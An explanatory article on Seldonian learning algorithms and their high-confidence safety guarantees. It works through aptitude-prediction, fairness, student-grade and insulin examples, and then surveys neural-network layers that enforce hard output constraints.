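# Hard constraints, chance constraints and multi-objective optimisation as routes to probabilistic safety guarantees for learned models

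## What a safety guarantee for a trained model can say

A safety guarantee for a trained model is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or how badly, the model may behave in ways its user has ruled out. Machine learning needs such statements because a program fits the model to examples, and users seldom know beforehand how it will treat a new case. Engineers have long had tools for keeping a computed solution within limits. A hard constraint excludes every solution that violates it, and a chance constraint requires a solution to behave acceptably with at least a stated probability when some quantity is uncertain. Multi-objective optimisation treats safety as one goal among several and looks for good trade-offs. In 2017 four computer scientists argued that none of these gives ordinary users a guarantee they can rely on. They proposed a class of learning algorithms that would, and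 named it Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the record of a US National Science Foundation meeting, describes state-of-the-art models as still lacking adequate safety guarantees. One group at the meeting discussed the trade-off between worst-case and statistical guarantees.

### Learning from a sample

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, start from a description that fits nearly all of machine learning. A learning algorithm searches a feasible set Θ, the set of all models it could return, for one that scores highest on an objective function f:

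θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over θ ∈ Θ.

Each θ is a solution, meaning one trained model. In a simple regression problem, Θ might be the set of all straight lines and f the negative mean squared error, so a higher f means more accurate predictions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make a sequence of decisions, Θ is a set of decision rules (policies) and f might be the expected reward.

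The difficulty is that f is an average over every case the model could ever meet, and nobody has that average. What the algorithm has is m examples. For regression the two quantities are

f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²] and f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The true average on the left is the population value, and the estimate on the right is the sample value. For a model fixed in advance, the sample value approaches the population value as m grows. But a learning algorithm chooses its model using sample values, so it partly favours models that happen to do better on the sample than in the population. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in safety estimates. Someone who estimates the risk of many candidate policies and deploys the least conservative one that still looks safe will tend to choose a policy whose risk they have underestimated.

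The user expresses a safety requirement as a function g, where a positive g(θ) means undesirable behaviour. The behavioural constraint is then g(θ) ≤ 0. This function is usually built from population averages, and the user may not know its value for any model.

### Never, rarely, and probably

People who call a learned model safe may mean any of these:

- The model never misbehaves, whatever the input.
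- The model misbehaves on at most a share α of new inputs.
- The learning algorithm returns an unacceptable model with probability at most δ.

Control engineers who know a system well can sometimes prove that it will never enter a predefined set of unsafe states. Thomas and colleagues consider such a proof impossible for machine learning in general, and according to the framework's website at UMass Amherst, an algorithm required to be certain could never act. Safety guarantees for trained models are therefore stated in terms of probabilities, namely the violation rate α and the confidence failure rate δ. These are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities that a user wants to keep small.

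The follow-up paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019), uses the example of a neural network that classifies tumours. A network is acceptable if its probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%, so α = 0.001. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital could train on any of many data sets, all drawn from the same patients. With algorithm P, 96% of the data sets lead to a network that misses 0.05% of malignant tumours, and 4% lead to one that misses 3.8%. With algorithm Q, every data set leads to a network that misses 0.2%.

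Once a network is trained, its miss rate is fixed and either stays within 0.1% or does not. The 4% figure describes P across the data sets that the hospital might have collected: on 4% of them, P produces a network that exceeds the limit. P therefore satisfies a limit of δ = 0.05, while Q breaks the limit on α every time and has a confidence failure rate of 1.

P is not necessarily the better choice for everyone. Averaged over data sets and patients, both algorithms miss 0.2% of malignant tumours (for P, 0.96 × 0.05% + 0.04 × 3.8%). A patient who will be assessed by whichever network the hospital ends up with runs the same risk either way, and someone who wants above all to avoid the 3.8% network would choose Q. Some methods limit exactly this overall average. The conformal guarantees that Prinster and colleagues extend have the form "expected loss at most α", where the expectation is over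 both the calibration data and the new case, so P and Q either both meet such a limit or both fail it.

Both levels fit into one formula. Let a be the algorithm, D the whole training set and a(D) the model it returns, and let U be the event that something undesirable happens on a new input. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on the framework, gives a constraint which in the present notation reads

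Pr( Pr(U | a(D)) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new inputs with the model held fixed, and the outer one is over training sets. A user can set α to the failure rate of the system already in service, so that the constraint limits the chance of replacing that system with a worse one. The general requirement is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where the training set D is the only source of randomness. Thomas and colleagues explain that if the algorithm were run on many separately drawn training sets, at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting models should be unacceptable. They also note the similarity to "probably approximately correct" learning, an older standard in learning theory. An algorithm that meets the requirement is called Seldonian, and it typically uses one part of the data to pick a model and another part to check it.

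The 2017 preprint rejects attaching the confidence directly to the model, which would mean looking for the best θ such that Pr(θ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ. A fixed θ is either safe or not, so the probability is 0 or 1, and the problem becomes choosing from a set of safe models that nobody can list. If the feasible set instead includes every model that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ, the risk of choosing an unsafe one can grow with the number of candidates. By Boole's inequality (the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances), this risk can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of models in the feasible set. With twenty unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

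A Bayesian would not accept the first half of this argument, because a prior makes it possible to assign a probability to a fixed model being safe. The objection from Boole's inequality applies to beliefs built from likelihoods or concentration inequalities (general bounds on how far an average strays from its expectation), and it does not settle whether an actual posterior has the same problem. But a posterior requires a prior, and the stated aim was that users should not need the expertise to choose one.

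These guarantees cover only what g measures. They don't protect against a harm the user didn't think to include in g, however small δ is, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction.

### Where the comparison comes from

The preprint argues for a new framework largely by criticising the existing tools. Under "potential remedies" it considers trusting the algorithm's impartiality, finding root causes, hard constraints, soft constraints (penalties added to the objective), multi-objective methods, chance constraints, and robust or risk-sensitive methods. It objects to each for much the same reason: using the tool safely requires knowledge that users rarely have, such as which models are safe, what distribution the data come from, or how heavily to weight a penalty. The preprint assumes that the user may be a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, and it aims to move the burden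 from that person to the designer of the algorithm.

This argument combines two claims. The mathematical claim is that the older tools do not bound the probability, over training data, of returning an unacceptable model. The usability claim is that even where a tool could be made to work, most people could not supply the inputs it needs. A theorem could refute the mathematical claim without refuting the usability claim.

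The 2019 paper keeps the comparison in its supplement but softens it. It adds "mostly" to the 2017 claim that chance-constrained algorithms are limited to problems where the user has significant knowledge, and a new passage says that multi-objective methods have their own uses and combine well with Seldonian ones. Prinster and colleagues still make the usability complaint in 2026. They describe users who want to hold risk at some level α but have to specify a penalty weight or a divergence budget instead, and can find the setting that gives α only by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian requirement to language models, with a set of prompts as D.

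### A line that predicts aptitude

The preprint tests the remedies on a regression problem small enough to solve exactly. An employer wants to predict the aptitude Y of job applicants from a score X for the quality of their résumés. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. Aptitude is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score is the true aptitude plus standard normal noise. The training data are 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each group. The model is a line, θ₁X + θ₂, and does not use the group, because résumés do not normally state it.

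The behaviour to avoid is systematically overrating one group relative to the other. Let d be the mean prediction error (prediction minus truth) in group A minus the mean prediction error in group B, so that a positive d means the model overrates group A relative to group B. Group A can receive higher predictions on average without being overrated, since its aptitudes really are higher.

Because the noise averages out, X has mean 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The mean errors are therefore θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 in A and −θ₁ + θ₂ + 1 in B, and subtracting gives

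d = 2(θ₁ − 1).

The intercept θ₂ drops out, since it shifts both groups alike. For the mean squared error, write X = Y + N, with N for the noise, and set the intercept to zero. An applicant's error is then (θ₁ − 1)Y + θ₁N. The average of Y² is 2 (a variance of 1 plus a squared mean of 1), the average of N² is 1, and the cross term averages to zero, so

MSE = 2(θ₁ − 1)² + θ₁².

A non-zero intercept would only add θ₂² to this. Setting the derivative 4(θ₁ − 1) + 2θ₁ to zero gives θ₁ = 2/3, the slope of the least-squares line with unlimited data. On a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3, this line underrates group A by a third of a point on average and overrates group B by the same amount, so d is −2/3. Thomas and colleagues also fitted lines to 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each, and the mean of d was −0.67.

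The cause is the squared error, not falsified aptitudes. A line with slope 1 passes all the noise in the résumé score into the prediction. Flattening the line reduces the noise but pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of zero, which is too low for most of A and too high for most of B. More data will not help, and neither will balancing the groups, which are already equal.

The preprint goes further and claims that no curve predicts better than (2/3)x, and the 2019 supplement repeats this. The claim is mistaken because the derivation replaces the true distribution of Y, an equal mixture of N(1,1) and N(−1,1), with a single normal of variance 2. The best predictor is x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), which is slightly curved. The mistake hardly affects the argument, because the curve has a mean squared error of about 0.66 and a d of about −0.65, so it discriminates nearly as much as the line. Separate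 lines for A and B would bring d to zero and the mean squared error down to 0.5, but the employer in the example does not know each applicant's group.

Suppose the user now requires |d| ≤ ε with ε = 0.1, so g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1. The slope θ₁ must then lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Error increases as the slope rises above 2/3, so the permitted line with the lowest error has θ₁ = 0.95.

| Slope θ₁ | d | Mean squared error |
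|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (least squares) | −0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.830 |
| 0.95 (best with \|d\| ≤ 0.1) | −0.10 | 0.9075 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

Fairness in this sense costs 36% more squared error. With the population known, that is the whole solution.

No line can keep every applicant's error within two points, because normal noise has no upper limit. The violation rate, the share of applicants whose error exceeds two points, is about 3.6% with the slope 0.95 and 1.4% with least squares, so least squares does better on α even though it fails the limit on d. A user therefore has to specify whether the guarantee limits an average across groups or the share of bad individual cases. As for δ, least squares on 1,000 applicants gives values of d that scatter around −0.67 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03, so it returns a line with |d| > 0.1 practically every time.

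The employer doesn't know the population values in the table. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the sample value of d for the line with slope 0.95 has a standard deviation of 0.06 around its true value of −0.10, so this acceptable line appears to break the limit in about half of samples. The line with slope 0.90, whose true d is twice the limit, appears to satisfy it in about one sample out of 25.

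## How Seldonian algorithms obtain their guarantee

A Seldonian algorithm adds a margin for sampling error to the sample estimate and returns a line only if the total is still within the limit. This step is ordinary statistics, but it doesn't explain why the guarantee still holds after the algorithm has searched for a good line, since the search favours lines that look better than they are.

### A problem for the designer

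An ordinary learning algorithm searches a set of models. Thomas and colleagues instead pose a search over algorithms, which they call the Seldonian optimisation problem:

maximise f(a) over a ∈ A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

A is the set of algorithms under consideration, and f(a) now scores a whole algorithm, for example by the average accuracy of the models it returns. Each constraint pairs a definition of undesirable behaviour, gᵢ, with its own confidence failure rate, δᵢ.

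Such a constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to any one trained model, so the designer must prove in advance that the algorithm satisfies it. The user then supplies g and δ and runs the algorithm. Finding the best a is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, whatever value of f it achieves.

The designer doesn't know which g a user will choose, so the design has to include an interface that lets users define g without calculating it. In the regression algorithms of the 2019 paper, the user provides a formula that produces unbiased estimates of g from data. For the employer's limit on d, the formula pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtracts the group B applicant's prediction error from the group A applicant's. Each difference is an unbiased estimate of d.

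The paper's classification algorithm accepts a constraint typed as an expression. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the difference between the false negative rates for men and women. Some expressions, such as a ratio of two rates, have no unbiased estimate, so the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them. Suppose the intervals for a classifier's acceptance rates are 45% to 50% for women and 50% to 55% for men. The lower bound on the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which meets a user's requirement of at least 0.8.

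### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

The regression algorithm first splits the data at random into two parts. It uses D₁, with 20% of the examples, to choose a single candidate model, θc, and D₂, with the remaining 80%, only to test that candidate.

The least-squares line has the lowest error but would fail the test every time, so candidate selection predicts the test result for each line it considers. It takes the sample value of d in D₁ and adds twice the margin that the test would add, given the size of D₂. It doubles the margin because a line that looks good in D₁ will usually look a little worse in D₂. Among the lines it predicts will pass, it picks the one with the lowest sample error. Lines it predicts will fail all score worse than those it predicts will pass, and their scores worsen the further the predicted value exceeds the limit, which steers the search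 back towards the permitted region. This search takes much more computation than least squares, and Thomas and colleagues list its computational demands on large data sets as an open problem.

The safety test then computes an upper bound U on g(θc) from D₂. Let Z₁, …, Zₖ be the k estimates of g(θc) that D₂ provides, with mean Z̄ and standard deviation s. Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = Z̄ + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2k),

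where b is the width of the range in which the estimates must lie. Student's t-test gives

U = Z̄ + t s/√k,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.64 for δ = 0.05 and a large k. If U ≤ 0, the algorithm returns θc. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof works with any bound U that, for any model fixed in advance, falls below the true g(θ) with probability at most δ over the draw of D₂. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for independent estimates within the stated range, whatever their distribution.

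If the algorithm returns a bad model, then g(θc) > 0, but U ≤ 0 because the model passed the test. U is therefore below g(θc), so the bound has failed. The candidate θc depends only on D₁, so it is fixed once D₁ is fixed. Since D₂ is independent of D₁, the bound then fails with probability at most δ. This is true for every possible D₁, and therefore also on average over D₁. The only other output is NSF, and the framework defines g(NSF) ≤ 0. Hence Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

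The guarantee requires only one thing of the search for θc, which is that it never uses D₂. It holds even if the search gets stuck or relies on wrong assumptions about the data, and even if the model is a neural network that nobody understands. A poor search leads to more NSFs or less accurate models, but it can't raise the failure rate above δ. One variant in the 2019 paper adds a fixed penalty on unfairness, weighted by λ, to the candidate search. The full guarantee holds even if the user chooses λ badly, because the test does not depend on λ.

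By the same reasoning, the safety test can certify a model trained by a third party, as long as the people who trained it never saw D₂. Prinster and colleagues write that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate an existing solution of this kind, which is true in the sense that it can't adjust the model.

If the search could also use D₂, the candidate would no longer be fixed in advance and the proof would fail. This would do little harm in the aptitude example, because neighbouring lines have almost identical sampling errors, so a sample that makes one line look safer than it is does the same for the others. With a large and varied set of models, however, the overall risk can grow towards the upper bound given by Boole's inequality.

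The general definition limits the chance of breaking each constraint separately, so two constraints at δ = 0.05 could in principle leave a 10% chance of breaking at least one. If an algorithm tests only a single candidate, however, the chance of returning a model that breaks any constraint is at most the largest δᵢ, because a candidate that breaks a constraint is returned only if it passes the test for that constraint.

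### The employer's 1,000 applicants

The constraint |d| ≤ 0.1 combines two limits, d ≤ 0.1 and −d ≤ 0.1. Thomas and colleagues split δ = 0.05 equally between them, which raises the multiplier in the t-test to about 1.96. This is stricter than necessary, since a line can violate only one limit at a time, but the example follows their practice.

For slopes near 1, prediction errors within each group have a standard deviation of about 1. The sample value of d from n held-out applicants, half from each group, then has a standard deviation of 2/√n. If the employer holds out 600 of the 1,000 applicants, the margin is

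1.96 × 2/√600 ≈ 0.16.

Even a line whose sample value of d is zero has an upper bound of 0.16, so the algorithm always returns NSF. Holding out 800 applicants, as the 20/80 division would, reduces the margin only to 0.14. The employer would have to hold out about 1,540 applicants before any line with a slope near 1 could pass.

Suppose the employer finds records of 10,000 applicants and holds out 6,000. The margin is now about 0.05, and a candidate passes if its sample value of d is within roughly 0.05 of zero.

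| Slope θ₁ | True d | Mean squared error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.830 | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.9075 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | −0.04 | 0.961 | 66% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 94% |

The line with slope 0.95, the best one within the limit, almost never passes. To have a good chance of returning a line, candidate selection has to aim for a smaller gap than the user asked for, which makes the line less accurate. If candidate selection picks the line with a sample value of zero among its own 4,000 applicants, the procedure returns a line for about 77% of data sets and a line that breaks the limit for fewer than one in 10,000, so the 5% guarantee is very conservative here.

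Hoeffding's inequality requires far more data than the t-test. It also requires a finite range b, which normal distributions don't have, so we follow Thomas and colleagues in assuming that scores and aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. The error of a line with slope 1 then lies between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors lies between −12 and 12, so b = 24. With 6,000 held-out applicants, or 3,000 pairs, the margin is 24√(ln 40/6000), or 0.60, about twelve times the margin of the t-test. To get it below 0.1, the employer would have to hold out about 212,000 applicants.

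Simulations in the 2019 paper agree with these figures. At the same limit and the same δ, the t-test version began to return a line in more than half of trials at around 10,000 applicants, and the Hoeffding version at around 300,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit in 200 trials at each data set size, and the t-test version returned one less often than δ allows.

The t-test needs less data because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is seldom exactly true. An algorithm that uses the t-test is therefore only quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues defend such algorithms by arguing that scientists routinely rely on the t-test, including in high-risk medical research. They also warn that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and ask designers to state them.

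The t-test's normality assumption does little harm for averages over thousands of prediction errors, but it can do a great deal for rare events. Suppose a tumour classifier misses 0.2% of malignant tumours when the limit is 0.1%, and is tested on 600 malignant tumours. In 30% of such samples it misses none. The sample standard deviation is then zero and the t-test adds no margin, so a network with twice the permitted miss rate passes 30% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error, but it would need about 1.5 million malignant tumours to certify even a network that never missed one. Thomas and colleagues suggest other bounds between these extremes, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance and still holds without normality.

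### When the answer is No Solution Found

Without NSF, a Seldonian algorithm would be useless to the employer with 1,000 applicants, because it would have to return some line and the data are insufficient to show that any line is safe. Counting NSF as safe solves this by definition, but it also means that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. Only the objective f penalises such an algorithm, so the designer has to make f give NSF a low score.

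Whether NSF is harmless depends on what the user does next. Thomas and colleagues have in mind cases where an earlier solution θ₀ is already in use and the user can keep it. If g measures how much worse a new model is than θ₀, then g(θ₀) = 0, so keeping θ₀ satisfies the constraint. The employer's limit on d is not defined relative to an earlier solution. After an NSF, the employer goes back to whatever came before, which could be a recruiter whose judgments are more biased than any of the lines and are not covered by the guarantee.

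In other cases there is nothing to fall back on and someone must deploy a model now. Thomas and colleagues concede in the 2019 supplement that the Seldonian formulation "may not be viable" for such applications. They still argue that a shortage of data is no reason to drop the constraint and use a method without guarantees, such as least squares. They suggest weaker requirements instead. For instance, an algorithm might return a model only if the available data cannot be used to show with high confidence that the model breaks the limit. However, they say that such variants do not give satisfying guarantees.

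The reply is sound, since the least-squares line is no fairer for being the only one available, but the employer still has no line to use. With 600 held-out applicants, a t-test could certify a line only if the employer accepted a limit on |d| above 0.16, or kept the limit at 0.1 and accepted a δ above 0.22. The employer would also have to decide this before seeing the test result. The employer does learn from the algorithm that 1,000 applicants are too few for the original request.

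However, an NSF result doesn't indicate its cause, which may not be a lack of data. Suppose the employer wants the two groups to have similar mean predictions as well as similar mean errors. The gap in mean predictions is 2θ₁ and the gap in mean errors is 2(θ₁ − 1). These always differ by 2, so no line can keep both small, and more applicants would not help. A Seldonian algorithm should return NSF here with high probability, which is the right answer, but the user can't distinguish it from an NSF caused by too little data. The 2019 paper lists how to explain an NSF among its open questions.

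A user who suspects a shortage of data will collect more and run the algorithm again. Each run has a failure rate of δ, so k runs can raise the chance of ever returning a bad model to as much as min{1, kδ}, or 50% for ten runs at δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues propose that future versions use confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often someone checks them.

NSF also makes δ easy to misread. The guarantee limits the probability that a run returns a bad model, but not the share of returned models that are bad. If a search were so poor that its candidate was always a line with d just beyond −0.1, the test would pass that line for about 2.5% of data sets. This is well within δ = 0.05, yet every line an employer received would break the limit. A user therefore can't conclude that a returned model is safe with probability 95%. That probability depends on how often the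 search proposes good candidates, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on the records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The task was to predict a student's grade point average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. As in the aptitude example, the constraint limited the difference between mean prediction errors, here for women and men. The limit and δ were both 0.05.

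Three standard methods (least squares, a neural network and a random forest) underrated women relative to men by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The gap was 0.03 for the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, both in its basic version and with an added penalty at λ = 0.1. The same penalty without a safety test left a gap of 0.26. The fairer linear models had slightly higher squared error. They did not predict every student's grades better, a misreading that the supplement explicitly corrects.

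Each of the 43,303 runs trained on all students except one, and the algorithm returned a solution every time. Because any two training sets were nearly identical, the runs amount to little more than a single draw of D, and they can't show whether the failure rate stays below δ.

The classification experiment is a better test. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

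- Disparate impact compares the shares of women and men whom the classifier predicts to succeed, and requires the smaller share to be at least 80% of the larger.
- Demographic parity limits the difference between those shares, here to 0.15.
- Equal opportunity limits the difference in false negative rates to 0.2.
- Predictive equality limits the difference in false positive rates to 0.2.
- Equalised odds concerns both kinds of error at once, with a tolerance of 0.35.

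Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each definition and each size of training set. In each trial, they drew a fresh training set from the student records and evaluated the result on a larger set of the remaining students. They compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with standard classifiers and two methods designed for fairness. Fairlearn accepts constraints on quantities such as error rates within a group, while Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between group membership and the classifier's output.

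Both the Seldonian and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had failure rates consistently below 5%. The standard classifiers were usually unfair at every training set size, and the two fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit under at least one definition of fairness. UMass describes this as "wildly unfair behavior", but the comparison was less even than that suggests. The available Fairlearn code enforced demographic parity and equalised odds, so the experimenters used equalised odds as a stand-in for the other three definitions. Fairness Constraints was built for disparate impact alone. More tellingly, both methods often returned unfair classifiers from small training sets even under the definitions they were designed for.

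The other methods always returned a classifier, whereas the Seldonian ones often returned NSF when data were scarce, and under some definitions their accuracy was also low. With enough data they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. The low failure rate on small training sets is partly due to NSF, since a trial without a classifier counts as a success under the definition. The failure rates therefore have to be read together with the rates of returning a solution.

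The third experiment concerned insulin. A person with type 1 diabetes may use a formula to decide how much to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR.

The parameters CF and CR differ between people, and a dose that is too high can lower blood sugar dangerously. Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials in pre-clinical testing. A physician first gives a range for each parameter, and on each simulated day the patient uses values drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm may then recommend one of 27 regions, each a quarter the size of the original. The constraint is that the new region must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the physician's ranges do, again with δ = 0.05.

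With so few options, the algorithm tests all 27 regions on the same days instead of dividing its data. It splits δ into 28 equal shares, one for each region and one for the estimate of current performance. This raises the t-test multiplier from 1.64 to about 2.9, so each comparison needs roughly three times as much data as a single test would.

In 200 trials for each amount of data, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never recommended a region that made low blood sugar more prevalent. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The comparison algorithm had the same 27 options and chose the region with the best estimated performance. Its objective penalised low blood sugar, but it still often made low blood sugar more prevalent, and its failure rate fell to 5% only after about 75 days of data.

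The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after a month, did so frequently from about 75 days, and always did with five months of data. Changing the policy also became safe at about 75 days, which Thomas and colleagues take to mean that the guarantee caused very little delay. But by then, the ordinary algorithm would usually have made a safe change too. The guarantee was useful for preventing unsafe changes during the first two months and for determining from the data when that period had ended.

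While preventing the harm that g constrained, the new policies increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, which g did not cover. When the experimenters made high blood sugar the constraint instead, each of the 27 regions either violated it or lowered overall performance, and the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. They then repeated the study on ten simulated adults with four different constraints, and the failure rate always stayed well below 5%. These experiments all used a simulator and a simple dosing formula, and the paper presents them as a proof of principle, not a treatment to deploy.

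### The Toolkit and later versions

The 2019 Seldonian algorithms ran on custom code. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, later presented a general package for software engineers who want to use such algorithms in their systems. The project's home page, Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, describes two main Python libraries, Engine and Experiments. Engine runs a Seldonian algorithm once on a user's data. Experiments runs it many times on data sets of different sizes to estimate how much data a constraint needs and how often the algorithm fails. A graphical interface lets users build constraints without writing code. The Toolkit can train only models with a fixed set of parameters, which excludes random forests, but Experiments can still compare random forests with Seldonian models.

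Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* uses the Toolkit to recreate the experiment with five definitions of fairness. Another Seldonian ML tutorial, on credit risk, notes that the algorithms are technically quasi-Seldonian because they use Student's t-test, so a newcomer who follows that tutorial will learn the approximate version first.

Later research has mostly applied the same requirement in new settings. Seldonian ML lists fairness constraints for contextual bandits (algorithms that choose one action at a time and see only the result of that action), reinforcement learning in environments that change over time, and classifiers that stay fair when used in a city with different demographics. Other work protects the guarantee against training data that an adversary has corrupted, or reduces the amount of data needed to limit statistical measures of risk. Researchers have also produced machine-checked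 proofs of the guarantees.

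## Hard constraints built into the model

Some requirements need no statistical test because a program can check them on every output. Suppose the employer wants every predicted aptitude to lie between −3 and 3. The program can replace any prediction above 3 with 3 and any below −3 with −3. The requirement then holds for every applicant, regardless of the line the algorithm returned or the data it learned from. For this requirement, both α and δ are zero, and the employer needs no held-out applicants to test it and never receives an NSF because of it.

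Clipping works because the employer knows the permitted set, here the interval from −3 to 3, before seeing any data. Engineers apply the same idea to outputs with many components, a machine's actions, and the model's parameters.

### Projecting outputs onto a permitted set

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, attach a final layer to a neural network. The network produces a raw output y for an input x, and the layer replaces y with a permitted output. Take one linear constraint a·y ≤ b, where the vector a and the number b are known and may depend on x. The permitted point nearest to y is

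P(y) = y − [max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²] a.

If y already satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the layer leaves y unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves y straight towards the boundary. Subtracting ta from y lowers a·y by t‖a‖², so dividing the excess by ‖a‖² gives the value of t that puts y on the boundary.

For example, suppose the first component of the output must be at least x times the second, and x = 1. Then a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. A raw output of (3, 5) gives a·y = 2, which exceeds b by 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, the layer subtracts a once and returns (4, 4).

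With several constraints there is generally no formula for the nearest permitted point, and correcting one violation can cause another. HardNet gives up on finding the nearest point. For constraints l ≤ Ay ≤ u, with one row of A per constraint, it computes

P(y) = y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying both sides by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, every value in Ay that was too low rises to its lower limit, every value that was too high falls to its upper limit, and the rest don't change.

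The formula requires that a permitted output exist for every input and that the rows of A be linearly independent, which means A can have no more rows than the output has components. When the rows are dependent, the result can fall outside the permitted set. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the independence requirement. Its layer takes subsets of the constraints, computes for each subset a point where those constraints hold with equality, discards the points that break any other constraint, and returns the nearest remaining point. Zhao, Lee and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains, however many constraints there are, but the number of subsets can grow too fast for the computation to be feasible. Twenty constraints on a two-component output give 210 subsets, while fifty constraints on a fifty-component output give about 10¹⁵.

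Engineers could add such a layer after training, but in most of this work they train the network with the layer in place, so that training makes the corrected output accurate. Min and Azizan also prove that if the underlying networks can approximate any continuous function, the constrained ones can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

### What the layer costs

In one of Min and Azizan's experiments, networks learned a function on the interval from −2 to 2 whose output had to stay out of certain regions. The 50 training points all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. The output of a network with a layer that enforces the constraints never entered a forbidden region, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network. The constraints improved accuracy because they carried information about inputs that the training data did not cover. A third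 network, trained with a penalty on violations, did worse than the ordinary one on both error (2.36) and average violation (0.69 against 0.60).

In another experiment, Min and Azizan measured how long the networks took to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. They compared the networks with IPOPT, a conventional solver, and with DC3, a 2021 method that computes some outputs from the equality constraints and then takes gradient steps to reduce inequality violations.

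| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Constraints broken, out of 100 | Time on test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| Ordinary network | −27.43 | 62 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 50 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |

The ordinary network reached its low objective value only by violating most of the constraints. The network with a penalty violated all 50 equality constraints, mostly by small amounts. HardNet's solutions were about 1.3% worse than the solver's, but it found them more than 170 times faster. HardNet took 17 times as long to train as the ordinary network.

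### Constraints without a formula

When the permitted set is curved, a layer usually has to approach it in steps, and the guarantee then depends on the number of steps and the starting point. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) covers convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Its layer alternates between two simpler projections and converges to the nearest permitted point. After finitely many steps, the equality constraints hold, but the inequality constraints may still be slightly violated. In their tests, Grontas and colleagues accepted a solution if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001.

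Obstacles make the permitted set non-convex, since the straight line between two safe positions may pass through an obstacle. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) replace the constraints with linear approximations around the current output, take a cautious step towards satisfying them, and repeat. They prove that violations shrink towards zero under conditions on the smoothness and slope of the total violation. They tested the method on a small steered vehicle planning ten steps ahead around an obstacle, with 500 corrections per plan and 100 starting positions. The obstacle constraint required a quantity to be at least 1, and it fell short by at most 0.006. The plans' objective values were on average 1.4% worse than optimal, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a network trained with a penalty. The vehicle's equations of motion, which were also constraints, were off by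 as much as 0.058, whereas DC3 satisfied them exactly.

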